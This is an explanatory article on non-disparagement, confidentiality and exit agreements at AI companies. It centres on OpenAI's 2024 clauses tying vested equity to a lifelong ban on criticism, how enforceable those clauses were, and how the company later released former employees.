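# Non-disparagement and confidentiality agreements at AI companies

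## What employment contracts stop AI staff from saying

Non-disparagement and confidentiality agreements are contracts in which people who work for a company promise to limit what they say about it. Employers in many industries use them. At AI companies they also matter to outsiders, because the people who know how a new model behaved in testing, or why it was released when it was, mostly work for the company that built it. The agreements became controversial in May 2024, when the press reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it and had put equity they had already earned at risk if they refused. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that more than 500 people may have signed. OpenAI's rivals Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since been criticised for their own terms.

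Non-disparagement clauses and confidentiality agreements are different promises, though public discussion often confuses them. A non-disparagement clause forbids a person to criticise a company, even if the criticism is true and based on public information. A confidentiality agreement, or non-disclosure agreement (NDA), forbids a person to disclose the company's non-public information, whether or not it is flattering. A person can be bound by one without the other, and the two usually come from different contracts signed years apart.

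### The contract at hiring

AI researchers normally sign a confidentiality agreement before starting work. xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded, described its agreement in an August 2025 lawsuit against Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), every employee must sign the agreement as a condition of employment. It covers "any and all confidential knowledge, data or information" belonging to the company, including anything non-public that a competitor could use against xAI. Employees may not disclose, use or publish any of this, during or after their employment, unless their work requires it or an xAI officer expressly authorises it.

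In return, the employee gets the job, with its pay and equity, and access to the company's secrets. A breach can have serious consequences. Employees at xAI agree that any violation does the company irreparable injury, and that it may seek a court order against them without posting a bond, which is security a court can require in case the order turns out to be wrong. xAI asked for treble and punitive damages against Li, and for an order keeping him out of generative AI work at OpenAI or any other competitor until it had confirmed that he no longer held its files. These are one side's allegations and demands, and the dispute was over copied files rather than public speech, but the same agreement also contains the promise not to publish.

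Current staff can also face discipline at work. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including media leaks, as misconduct.

### The contract on leaving

A departing employee may receive an exit agreement, also called a severance or separation agreement. Its main term is a release of claims, in which the employee gives up the right to sue over the employment or the way it ended. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces job-discrimination law, explains in *Q&A-Understanding Waivers of Discrimination Claims in Employee Severance Agreements* that the employer must offer "consideration" in return, meaning something of value to which the employee is not already entitled. Extra months of salary qualify, but holiday pay the employee has already earned does not. In the technology layoffs of early 2023, Twitter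 offered up to three months of pay and benefits and Salesforce up to five, according to Fortune's *Non-disparagement agreements aren’t gag orders, but they are fairly standard during layoffs* (2023).

Anyone who signs a valid release and sues anyway can expect the court to dismiss the claim. The EEOC describes a laid-off car-plant worker who signed a release and took $100,000, then sued over harassment and discrimination. The court found that she had signed knowingly and voluntarily. But no release can take away the right to file a charge with the EEOC.

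Employers attach further promises to the release, and the same severance money usually pays for all of them. The best known is the non-disparagement clause. According to the employers' law firm Ogletree Deakins, "disparaging" is a considerably broader term than "defamatory", which applies to statements that are both untrue and harmful. FindLaw, a legal reference site, notes that there is little guidance on when a remark becomes disparaging. People who sign therefore have trouble knowing what they can safely say. A sample clause on Global Nerdy, a technology worker's blog, bars the signer from criticising the company's services, business or integrity, or its directors, officers, employees or agents, in a professional or personal capacity, and from inducing anyone else to do so.

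Employers have a reason to seek non-disparagement agreements when employees leave. Current employees can lose their jobs for attacking the company in public. That deterrent ends when they leave, so the company pays severance in exchange for a promise not to disparage it.

Many exit agreements also forbid signers to reveal the terms, and stricter versions forbid them even to mention that the agreement exists. This secrecy adds to the harm done by the ban on criticism, because outsiders who hear nothing from a former employee cannot tell whether that person is content or contractually barred from criticising the company. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* argued that outsiders may take this silence as a sign that there was little to criticise. Signers who break the secrecy term can face a claim for damages, just as they can for the criticism itself.

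An arbitration clause, which can appear in a hiring contract or an exit agreement, sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a judge and jury. Employees seldom receive separate compensation for agreeing to one. If an employee sues in court anyway, a judge may halt the case and send it to arbitration.

A dispute unrelated to AI safety shows how these terms work together. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, signed a severance agreement in 2017 and published a critical memoir, *Careless People*, in 2025. Meta, Facebook's parent company, went to arbitration. An emergency arbitrator found that Meta was likely to win and, as The Washington Times (2025) reported, barred her from promoting the book and from disparaging the company, whether or not she believed her remarks to be true. According to her later lawsuit, which Fortune (2026) covered, Meta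 wants $50,000 for each violation. PPC Land reports that Meta is also seeking compensatory and punitive damages and any book proceeds attributable to the alleged violations. Meta maintains that the book is full of inaccuracies, but the interim order did not depend on whether it is.

### Exceptions and their wording

A carve-out is an exception written into a clause, for example for reports to a regulator. How much it protects an employee depends on its wording. The sample on Global Nerdy exempts only truthful statements that law, regulation or legal process requires. That would cover testimony under subpoena but, read literally, not an employee's voluntary letter to a regulator, since no law required the letter. An earlier edition of OpenAI's policy (OpenAI, 2024) used broader wording that someone reporting voluntarily can rely on: the company does not prohibit anyone from "electing to report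 concerns" to government agencies or providing them with documents.

### What employers say the terms are for

Farella Braun + Martel, a law firm that advises employers, says in *Employers Should Review Common Severance Agreement Terms Due to New NLRB Decision* that confidentiality and non-disparagement provisions can protect sensitive personnel data and proprietary business information. This justifies confidentiality better than it justifies a ban on criticism, which also covers remarks that reveal no such information. The more natural defence of the ban is that it protects the company's reputation. A dismissed employee can tell one side of a story in public, and the company often cannot answer without exposing private details or inviting a lawsuit. Amy Spurling, who runs a company that sells software to personnel departments, told Fortune that companies want signatures on the release of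 legal claims "so employees can’t sue them".

The clauses are also common outside AI. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel writes that employers have "routinely" included them in severance agreements, and Ogletree Deakins, another law firm, says employers often use non-disparagement terms but seldom litigate them. These are lawyers' impressions rather than counts of contracts, but they suggest that such a clause in an AI company's severance template is weak evidence of a plan to hide safety problems. It is more telling to look at what the company offers in exchange, how long the ban lasts and whether the signer may talk about it.

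### One researcher, four statements

Suppose a researcher signed a confidentiality agreement when joining an AI company and an exit agreement when leaving. The exit agreement contains a non-disparagement clause and a secrecy term. Neither contract has a carve-out unless the table lists one. The researcher makes the first three statements in public and the fourth to a government agency.

| Statement | Clause it would breach | What could protect it |
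|---|---|---|
| "The company's published safety plan is weak" | Non-disparagement clause | Perhaps US labour law, if the speaker was not a supervisor and the remark concerns working conditions |
| "An internal test failed before launch" | Confidentiality agreement, and probably the non-disparagement clause | EU whistleblower law, in limited circumstances; a carve-out for regulators would not help |
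| "I signed an agreement not to criticise them" | Secrecy term | A carve-out allowing people to mention the clause, or US labour law for non-supervisory staff |
| Tells a regulator about the failed test | Confidentiality agreement, and possibly the non-disparagement clause | A carve-out for government reports, or a whistleblower statute that covers the subject |

The labour-law entries rest on the National Labor Relations Act, which gives non-supervisory employees the right to discuss their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board, which applies the Act, ruled that an employer breaks the law merely by offering these employees a severance agreement with overbroad gag terms (Thompson Coburn, 2026). The decision was still the governing standard in June 2026, according to Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?*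 (2026). It seems to cover the researcher's remark about having signed an agreement fairly well, but it covers the attack on the safety plan less well, because a plan for preventing a model from harming the public is not obviously a working condition. The decision may not protect a researcher who supervised a team.

Whether an employee may disclose a failed safety test depends on who they tell. Under OpenAI's current policy, staff are always free to report concerns to an outside authority without notifying the company first, and the policy lists the California Attorney General as a place to take "potentially catastrophic safety issues". Giving the same facts to a newspaper would count as a leak. In an appendix for the European Union, OpenAI acknowledges that the law there may also protect public disclosure, for instance if the person reported the matter and nobody took appropriate action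 in time, or if there is an imminent danger to the public interest. American whistleblower law also covers only certain subjects. According to Whistleblower Network News, lawyers for OpenAI whistleblowers have invoked two federal provisions, the Defend Trade Secrets Act and Rule 21F-17. The rule concerns reports of possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and a failed safety test is not automatically a securities violation.

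### Criticism and disclosure

If the company withdraws the non-disparagement clause, the researcher may call the published safety plan weak but still may not say that the internal test failed, because the duty of confidentiality comes from the agreement made at hiring, not the exit agreement. Someone who gives up the severance by refusing to sign anything on leaving is in the same position.

An unpublished safety finding is normally confidential until the company clears it for publication, even if nobody has marked it secret. Under a definition like xAI's, a test result is "data" belonging to the company, and employees may not share it without an officer's permission. Companies do claim technical results as confidential. In a separate suit against OpenAI, xAI listed confidential performance metrics and future research directions among its trade secrets, according to the law firm Beck Reed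 Riden. A safety evaluation result is similar to a performance metric. Once the company publishes the result, it is no longer confidential, and only a non-disparagement clause could stop a former employee from saying that it looks bad.

Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who went on to lead research at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in a comment under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that confidentiality agreements already prohibit any criticism based on what a person observed inside a company. The disparagement clause would then matter only for criticism that draws on public information. This may overstate the reach of confidentiality a little. A statement such as "I lost trust in the leadership" draws on inside experience but reveals no data, and a company would have a harder time treating it as a leaked secret. Even so, a former employee who is allowed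 to share that opinion but not the facts behind it will struggle to persuade a sceptical listener.

OpenAI draws a similar line. When it published its revised policy in January 2026, OpenAI (2026) distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. It said that its confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, subject to their right to make protected disclosures, for which the law forbids employers to punish them. Proposals for wider disclosure have to answer the harder question of how much safety information a company may fairly call a trade secret.

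### Equity that the holder cannot freely sell

Severance is usually worth weeks or months of pay, but equity can be worth far more. AI companies pay staff partly in shares or similar interests that vest over time, meaning employees earn them in instalments by staying. If a grant of 4,000 shares vests evenly over four years, someone who leaves after three years keeps 3,000 and loses the rest. Grants often include a "cliff", a minimum period of service before anything vests.

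Vested equity in a private company is hard to turn into cash. No stock exchange lists the shares, and startups typically restrict sales to manage who owns them, as Business Insider has reported. Holders have to wait for the company to arrange a sale, often through a tender offer, in which current and former employees can sell to investors on terms the company sets. xAI says it arranged for buyers to take more than $4.7 million of Li's shares in June 2025 and another $2.2 million the following month. Barnes recalled that OpenAI offered only occasional chances to sell and did not let her donate her equity or give it to a colleague in the meantime.

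A company that controls who can sell its shares can put pressure on former staff by leaving them out of the next sale, without confiscating their equity. If it also makes vested equity depend on signing an exit agreement, departing staff must sign to keep, or ever be able to sell, what they have already earned, whereas ordinary severance pays them extra for signing.

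## OpenAI's exit agreements and the threat to vested equity

OpenAI had made vested equity depend on an exit agreement since 2019, as one of its executives later acknowledged, but few people outside the company knew this until May 2024. That month OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, resigned, as did Jan Leike, who led a team with him on the safety of future AI systems. Leike at first wrote only "I resigned". In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) offered an explanation for former employees' silence. She had seen an exit agreement that barred them for life from criticising OpenAI and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it or later broke it could lose all their vested equity. Five days later, on 22 May, Vox published key documents that former employees had supplied.

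### The condition in the equity documents

OpenAI granted its staff units in Aestas Management Company, LLC, rather than ordinary shares. OpenAI controlled this holding company, which held an interest in a second company, Aestas, LLC. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) sets out the second company's rules. By default, a quarter of a grant vested after one year and the rest vested monthly over the next three years.

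Under section 7.5(c), a person who left could lose even vested units. They had 60 days to deliver a general release of claims against the company and its other members. If they missed the deadline, their units would be "cancelled and reduced to zero" as of the day they left, and they would have to return any distributions they had received since then. The rule also applied when an employee died, in which case their estate had to sign the release.

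Section 7.5(c) also required this release of claims to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company". It listed a few rights that OpenAI could not make a departing employee give up, such as claims over events after the departure, but freedom to criticise the company was not among them. A new recruit who noticed the demand for a release had little reason to expect that it would include a promise of silence. Employees therefore took on the risk of forfeiture when they accepted their units, but saw the promises OpenAI wanted only when they left.

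### Sixty days and seven days

OpenAI's (2024) exit papers began with a separation letter. It confirmed the resignation, stopped any further vesting and reminded the employee to sign "a release of claims agreement within 60 days" in order to keep any vested units. The letter did not mention criticism or secrecy, which were covered in the release itself.

The release became "null and void" if the employee did not sign it within seven days. An employee who missed that deadline still had more than seven weeks left under the equity rules, but needed OpenAI either to issue another copy or to accept a release drafted by the employee's own lawyer. OpenAI could reject the lawyer's version because the release had to be acceptable to the company.

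In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days, even though the Aestas agreement allowed 60. When one employee asked for another week to review them, a representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. When a second asked for two more weeks, the representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity" and added that "we're just doing things by the book". The deadline left little time to find a lawyer, and the sums at stake could run to millions of dollars. Most of the former employees gave in, according to Vox.

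### What the release demanded

In return for signing the release, the employee would "retain all equity Units, if any, vested as of the Termination Date", but would receive no severance pay or anything else. Along with making other promises, the employee gave up a long list of legal claims, including claims for discrimination, defamation and retaliation against whistleblowers, except those that the law does not allow people to waive.

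The non-disparagement clause barred "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party about OpenAI, its officers, directors, employees, investors or affiliates. It had no exception for true statements. It also had no end date, which is why Piper described the ban as lifelong. The clause applied only to statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", so a former employee who published a sober technical critique could have argued that harm was not the aim, but they would have done so with their equity at risk.

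Signers also promised to keep the terms of the release confidential "now and forever". They could tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and their immediate family. If one of those people told anyone else, the signer was liable for the breach.

In the exit agreement, OpenAI also restated the duty of confidentiality in broad language. Its examples of proprietary information included "staffing, practices, contract provisions and philosophies", and signers needed the chief operating officer's written consent to disclose any of it. The confidentiality agreement they had signed when hired also remained in force.

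The penalty clause made signers liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur" from a breach of these promises. OpenAI could also take back whatever it had given under the release, expressly including equity, and recover its legal fees. Under this wording, someone who signed in 2024 and disparaged the company in 2034 could still lose the units and owe damages as well. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* pointed out that this liability was uncapped and could in principle exceed everything the signer owned. OpenAI would still have had to prove its losses, normally in private arbitration in San Francisco, where each side paid half the costs and the loser paid the winner's lawyers.

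The release's exceptions let signers file charges with any state or federal agency, give it information and take part in its investigations. Signers also kept their rights under the National Labor Relations Act and could disclose information about sexual harassment or abuse, unless they were the accused. But they gave up any money from OpenAI that an agency might win on their behalf, and none of the exceptions covered voluntary statements to the press or the public about the safety of OpenAI's models. Whistleblowers later challenged OpenAI's terms before the SEC under Rule 21F-17.

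### How far "non-interference" reached

In the passage just before the ban on disparagement, signers promised "not to interfere with OpenAI's relationship with" its current or prospective employees, founders, portfolio companies, suppliers, vendors or investors. Readers disagreed about its meaning. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* interpreted it as a ban on any action that might damage the company's finances. Under that interpretation, a signer could owe damages for writing an unfavourable report as a safety evaluator, or for making a rule that reduced OpenAI's value as a government official, even without saying anything disparaging.

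Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had been under one of the agreements himself, thought this was a serious misreading. He argued that the promise was meant only to stop people from taking OpenAI's business relationships, for instance by luring away its staff or suppliers. He still called it "highly inappropriate" for OpenAI to have issued the agreements so widely. An update to the post on 1 June 2024 added his objection and said that the writers, as non-lawyers, were not confident he was wrong. One of them nevertheless defended the broad reading in the comments, arguing that "interference" in contracts typically means anything that disrupts, damages or impairs a business.

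The wording mostly supports Hilton's narrower reading. The list of protected relationships leaves out customers and regulators, which a ban on every kind of commercial harm would be expected to include. The penalty clause also refers to "non-solicitation obligations set forth in this Agreement", and the promise not to interfere is the only one in the release that fits this description. This is not decisive, because the same clause mentions non-competition obligations, and the release has no separate promise not to compete. The broad reading is still possible, since someone whose critical report persuades an investor to withdraw has literally interfered with OpenAI's relationship with that investor. A signer could not be certain that an arbitrator would choose the narrower reading.

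The disagreement matters for former staff in policy and safety testing, whose ordinary work could cost OpenAI money. It makes little difference to open criticism, which the non-disparagement clause restricted anyway.

### The threat to block sales

OpenAI first warned one former employee that it could cancel his units. After he declined the first agreement and sought legal advice, the company changed its approach, according to Vox. The later papers warned that if he did not sign, "you will not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or in other opportunities to sell that the company might arrange.

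This could do almost as much damage as cancellation, because holders could not transfer their interests without the company's consent.

OpenAI's Aestas agreement supported the threat. Its section on tender offers let the manager, a company called OpenAI GP, decide how many units people could sell, when and at what price, and choose "the unitholders and purchasers who may participate". The section did not require OpenAI GP to treat holders equally.

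The agreement gave OpenAI other powers over people who had left. It could buy out a former employee's interest at any time for cash at fair market value, ending their share in any later growth. It could also cancel vested units after removing a member on certain grounds. Apart from two technical grounds, OpenAI had to find "Cause" or decide in good faith that the person's continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests or those of its affiliates. This is somewhat narrower than Vox's description of a power to wipe out the equity of any employee the company terminated. It is unclear whether OpenAI could have used this power against someone who had already left and only later criticised the company. Still, "materially adverse" is loose enough to explain why the former employees who spoke to Vox feared that if OpenAI gave up one means of retaliation, it would still have the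 others.

Vox asked OpenAI whether it had used tender offers in this way or planned to. A spokesperson said former employees had historically been "eligible to sell at the same price regardless of where they work" and that the company did not expect this to change. The reply covered people who had joined a competitor but did not directly address those who had refused to sign. Vox could not establish who had authorised the threat, and it did not report a case in which OpenAI had excluded someone from a sale for refusing to sign.

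### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that he quit the company "due to losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Kokotajlo did not sign the exit agreement the company offered him.

Under the equity documents, departing employees who refused to sign lost every vested unit once the 60 days had passed. Kokotajlo confirmed publicly that he expected to lose all of his. According to Piper, leaving without signing required him to give up what would probably have become a huge sum of money.

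In exchange, he kept his freedom to criticise OpenAI and to say that the agreement existed, as well as his right to sue the company. The confidentiality duty he took on when he was hired still applied.

After Piper's report, OpenAI told her that it had never cancelled a current or former employee's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. If that is correct, Kokotajlo still owned the units he thought he had given up. But he had no such assurance when he made his decision, and neither did the employees who signed because they could not afford the same risk.

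### Did OpenAI ever cancel anyone's equity?

OpenAI has consistently said that it has never taken away vested equity. In a fuller statement to Vox on 22 May, it said this was true "even when people didn't sign the departure documents". Neither of the two Vox reports identified anyone whose units OpenAI had cancelled. In the second, Piper accepted that OpenAI could truthfully make this claim while threatening to keep people out of tender offers.

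Sources close to the company told Piper that, as they understood it, a promise not to cancel equity was a change of policy. When she asked a spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI's documents allowed it to cancel equity and its staff raised the possibility with people who hesitated to sign, yet the company may never have done so. That matters a great deal to someone who refused to sign and kept their units, but much less to someone who had already signed because the threat looked real.

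OpenAI began releasing most signers from their non-disparagement obligations later that month.

### Who signed the papers, and who knew

Four executives' names appear on the documents that Vox published.

| Document | Date | Who signed for OpenAI | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aestas, LLC agreement | 10 April 2023 | Sam Altman, chief executive | Loss of vested units without a release in 60 days; control of tender offers |
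| Separation letter | 2024 | Diane Yoon, vice-president of people, and Jason Kwon, as general counsel | Reminder of the 60-day condition |
| General release | 2024 | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | Non-disparagement, secrecy, damages; seven days to sign |

On 18 May, the day after Piper's first report, Altman apologised on X. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about potential equity cancellation but said OpenAI had never used it. He wrote that this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have." In a message to staff that leaked to Vox, Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, wrote that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team did catch this ~month ago". He took the blame for it going unnoticed for so long.

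Kwon's date has some independent support. A former employee from 2017, when OpenAI was purely a non-profit, commented under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that they had held no equity and that their exit agreement contained no threat to it. According to the post, OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise not to criticise it since at least 2017. The ban on criticism therefore seems to predate the threat to equity that later enforced it.

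Altman's denial is harder to assess. He signed the Aestas agreement three times, once for the manager and twice on behalf of members. Gizmodo took the leaked documents to suggest that he did know. His signature alone does not prove this, because the release condition is on page 51 of a dense legal agreement, and a chief executive could easily sign one on a lawyer's advice without reading every clause. Even if he had read the condition, he would have seen a demand for a release of claims and no mention of criticism. The signature does show that he formally approved the rule allowing forfeiture, whether or not he understood how staff were using it. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses had entered the documents without his knowledge, and the company did not answer directly.

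It is difficult to believe that nobody at OpenAI had noticed the provision before the spring of 2024. The short separation letter stated plainly that people with vested units had to sign a release to keep them, and Kwon's name was on it as general counsel, OpenAI's most senior lawyer. Perhaps the company reused a template with his signature and he seldom looked at it, but the employees who sent the letters and answered questions about them evidently knew of the condition, because they cited it. Kwon's message more plausibly means that nobody senior had recognised the provision as a problem.

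In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Fortune (2025) reported that one of them, Todor Markov, attached a declaration calling Altman "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the exit agreements and how far he was involved. According to Futurism, Altman had told a company-wide meeting about the clause that he had not known it existed, and shortly afterwards Vox published the documents with his signature.

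Markov's declaration is useful evidence of what Altman told his staff. The published extracts seem to rely on the same signature everyone else has seen for their claims about what Altman knew. Markov had also moved to Anthropic, a competitor, by the time he made the declaration. The judge refused to accept the brief because it contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal questions, so she made no finding on whether Markov was right.

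### Would the agreement have held up?

An employee could have objected that OpenAI's release lacked valid consideration, since it offered only units they had already earned. OpenAI could have replied that the units had always come with a condition, so an employee who signed received something they would otherwise have lost.

That reply is reasonable for a simple release of claims, which the equity documents had required from the start, but much weaker for the promises OpenAI added. An employee who offered a simple release would seem to have met the condition and earned the right to keep the units, so OpenAI would have given nothing in return for silence. The company's best answer would have been its right to insist on a release in a form and substance acceptable to it. But section 7.5(c) describes a release of claims about matters up to the day of departure, whereas a ban on criticism controls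 what a person does afterwards. It would be hard to read a power to approve the text of a release as a power to add lifelong obligations of a different kind.

The release gave OpenAI some protection by having signers declare that they were acting voluntarily and without duress, and that they had either used a lawyer or chosen not to. An employee could have used the emails in which OpenAI refused extra time to get legal advice to dispute this.

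California law gave former employees another argument. Section 206.5 of the state's Labor Code voids a release that an employer demands before paying wages already due. If vested units counted as wages, OpenAI could not lawfully have required people to sign away claims to keep them. The company could have responded that units are a share in future profits rather than wages, or that employees had not fully earned them until they met every condition. It could also have disputed whether California law applied to the forfeiture, because California law governed the release but the forfeiture clause was in a Delaware company's agreement.

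The promise of silence could also be challenged separately. Section 12964.5 of California's Government Code protects people who disclose conduct at work that they have reason to believe is unlawful, and the exceptions in OpenAI's release did not clearly cover all such disclosures. The statute would have helped someone reporting harassment or fraud more than someone arguing that OpenAI's research was reckless but legal. A commenter under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* suggested that enforcing the clause against people whose new jobs required them to criticise AI companies might be an unlawful restriction on doing business.

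Under the release, if a court struck out one term, the others remained in force. A former employee who regained the right to criticise OpenAI could therefore still have been unable to sue it.

Vox consulted four experts in employment and labour law and quoted one by name, the California attorney Chambord Benton-Hayes, who called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual". In that remark, which Business Insider also carried, she criticised the practice but did not call the contract void. Beth Barnes, who had signed the release when she left OpenAI, wrote that she understood from later legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. She did not give the lawyers' reasoning.

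No court appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI could make its staff choose between their equity and their right to criticise it. According to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), a federal jury sided with OpenAI and Altman in Musk's lawsuit, but that case was about OpenAI's for-profit arm and its founding mission.

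## How OpenAI released former employees in May 2024

OpenAI gave up the most criticised terms within a week of Piper's first report, without a court ruling. In his post of 18 May, Altman promised that the company would not take vested equity from people who refused to sign. He also invited former employees worried about an old agreement to contact him, and wrote that "we'll fix that too". Signers who wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI therefore had to ask its chief executive to release them.

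Four days later OpenAI told Vox that it was contacting former employees itself and would release those who had signed "a standard exit agreement" from their non-disparagement obligations. It sent the messages on 23 May and told current staff as well. Andrew Carr, who had left in 2021, posted the full memo on X, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI backpedals on scandalous tactic to silence former employees* (2024).

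### What OpenAI promised

In a statement carried by NBC Los Angeles, OpenAI said it would never take away vested equity, would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers, and would release former employees from existing clauses "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

OpenAI's broadest promise was about equity. It wrote in its memo that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not the recipient had signed, so the promise covered people like Kokotajlo who had refused. Its promise about future exit papers was narrower. OpenAI removed the ban on criticism but did not commit to stop asking departing staff to give up their legal claims.

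In a mutual clause, the company also promises not to disparage the former employee. OpenAI did not name the people with such clauses. In the comments under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, Piper wrote that they included Sutskever and probably the leaders of Anthropic, several of whom had left OpenAI to found it. Hilton's "strong guess" was that the exception covered only the original Anthropic group and perhaps a handful of other senior people.

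There is a reasonable case for treating mutual non-disparagement agreements differently, since each side had received something for its silence. If OpenAI had released only the former employee, it would still have been bound by its own promise. It could have offered to end both promises together, though. The exception for mutual agreements probably affected few people, but they were among those who knew most about how OpenAI's leaders made decisions.

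### The wording of the emails

Former employees compared their emails and found that OpenAI had sent different versions. One quoted an email saying that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". Another email said that OpenAI "is releasing you from any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision". Barnes reported that OpenAI would release her from those two provisions in her exit agreement and did "not intend to enforce" similar provisions in other documents she had signed.

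A former employee from 2017, who had never held equity, thought the emails differed because only the later exit agreements had threatened people's equity units. This does not fully explain the variation, because Barnes had held equity and was also told she was released only from particular provisions, not the whole agreement.

The differences matter because some ways of giving up a contractual right are more secure than others. A signed amendment changes the contract itself, so both sides have to agree to it. OpenAI's general release, the main exit document, allowed amendments only "by a writing signed by the Parties". Barnes cited this rule when she called the legal status of her email unclear, because the company had sent her a notice rather than a new document for both of them to sign.

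A party that waives a contract term gives up its right to rely on a term that benefits it, without changing the text. The other party does not normally have to sign. California law governed OpenAI's release, and section 1541 of the state's Civil Code, as reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, provides that a written release ends an obligation "with or without new consideration". The former employee therefore did not have to give OpenAI anything in return. The exit agreement also mentioned waivers separately from amendments and did not require both parties to sign waivers. An email with the words "is releasing you" could therefore be effective even if it failed as an amendment.

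That resolves much of Barnes's doubt, though a former employee might still have to prove the waiver. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 336. Affirmative Defense* (2025), a model jury instruction, requires "clear and convincing evidence" that the other party knew of the obligation and freely and knowingly gave up its right. An email from OpenAI, backed by its public statement, would be good evidence of both.

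A statement that the company "does not intend to enforce" a contract gives less protection than a release. The clause remains in place, and new managers could decide to enforce it. Someone who criticised OpenAI in reliance on the statement could argue that the company had waived its rights or could not fairly go back on its word. That is a decent argument, but they might have to make it while being sued for damages. Google has made a similar promise about one of its own clauses.

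The weaker wording had the advantage of applying to the whole agreement. The firmer wording covered only non-disparagement and non-solicitation, so it did not change the secrecy term or the employee's release of legal claims. Under the exit agreement, waiving one provision did not waive any other unless OpenAI expressly said so.

### Announcing a release from a secret agreement

This gap made it hard for former employees to announce that they had been released. The 2017 employee wanted to acknowledge the email publicly, but noticed that the duty to keep the old agreement secret still seemed to apply. Even saying "OpenAI released me from my non-disparagement agreement" would reveal what the agreement had contained. The employee asked the personnel department for permission before saying anything in public, and the department gave it.

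Another commenter assumed that a promise not to enforce "the Agreement" also covered its secrecy term. That is the natural reading, but it did not help people whose emails mentioned only two provisions. By then Vox had published the standard exit papers, so OpenAI would have struggled to show that such an announcement harmed it, but a cautious signer could still reasonably want written permission.

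*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* proposed a way round the problem, based on "warrant canaries". These are statements on a company's website that it has never received a secret government demand for customer data. If a demand arrives, the company removes the statement, so readers can infer what happened without the company breaking its duty of secrecy. Under the proposal, former employees who were free to criticise OpenAI would say so in public, and the post would record this on a list of former staff. As more people came forward, the silence of the others would become more informative.

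The method has a weakness that warrant canaries largely avoid. One commenter noted that American law makes it hard for the government to force people to speak, and especially to lie, but that the same protection may not apply to private contracts. In theory, a company could write an agreement that required signers to deny being bound by it. The commenter thought OpenAI's existing agreement posed little risk of this, because it was hard to imagine the company suing someone for not volunteering a false denial.

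### How many people OpenAI released

Around the start of June 2024, the list suggested that more than 500 people may have signed. Five of them had publicly said they had been released. A footnote counted seven people who had publicly said they were not subject to the terms.

The figures of 500 and five don't show that OpenAI released only one signer in a hundred. The 500 came from an incomplete list of former staff, some of whom turned out never to have signed. For this reason, Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Safety Institute and two others were removed from the examples of people in sensitive jobs. The five is a count of public announcements, not of emails from OpenAI.

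The authors nevertheless suspected that OpenAI had left some people out, and worried most about those working in AI policy and safety testing. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) had reported that OpenAI released "a majority" of past employees, so some may not have been released.

Piper disagreed with the suspicion. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the release later told her they had received one, and many others confirmed that they had too. She saw nothing these people had in common that would have let OpenAI release them while keeping most of the others bound by their agreements. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received an email, apart from people with mutual clauses. Those who had signed before 2019 did not reliably receive an email, but could reliably get a release by writing to human resources.

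Hilton, who had also been released, gave ordinary reasons why so few people had spoken up: some were still deciding what to say, others did not want to be associated with a controversy, and most did not want to disparage their former employer anyway. One of the post's authors accepted that few rank-and-file staff would make statements but was still surprised that people in policy roles had stayed silent.

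Piper's evidence is better than the list's on this point because she had private contact with people who had no reason to announce anything, whereas the list could include only those willing to go public. Her evidence does not establish that OpenAI reached everyone. People who had signed before 2019 and did not know they could ask for a release may have continued to believe that the clause bound them.

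### New rules for selling equity

The May messages did not settle which former employees could sell their units. In late May, a former employee asked OpenAI whether it would exclude anyone from tender offers "under any circumstances", and whether it would ever force former staff to sell their units back. He had received no answer when CNBC published *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* on 11 June 2024. OpenAI told CNBC that it was responding to individual inquiries.

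OpenAI had held three rounds of sales since 2021. Former employees typically sold months after current staff. In at least two rounds, they could sell no more than $2 million each, while current staff could sell up to $10 million. People who had joined competitors could not take part in the official tender and had to sell through separate transactions. OpenAI said it had to give everyone in a tender the same information, which had included detailed financial data and unannounced dealings with Microsoft. This is a fair reason to keep documents from a rival's employees, but it does not explain the lower limit for other former staff.

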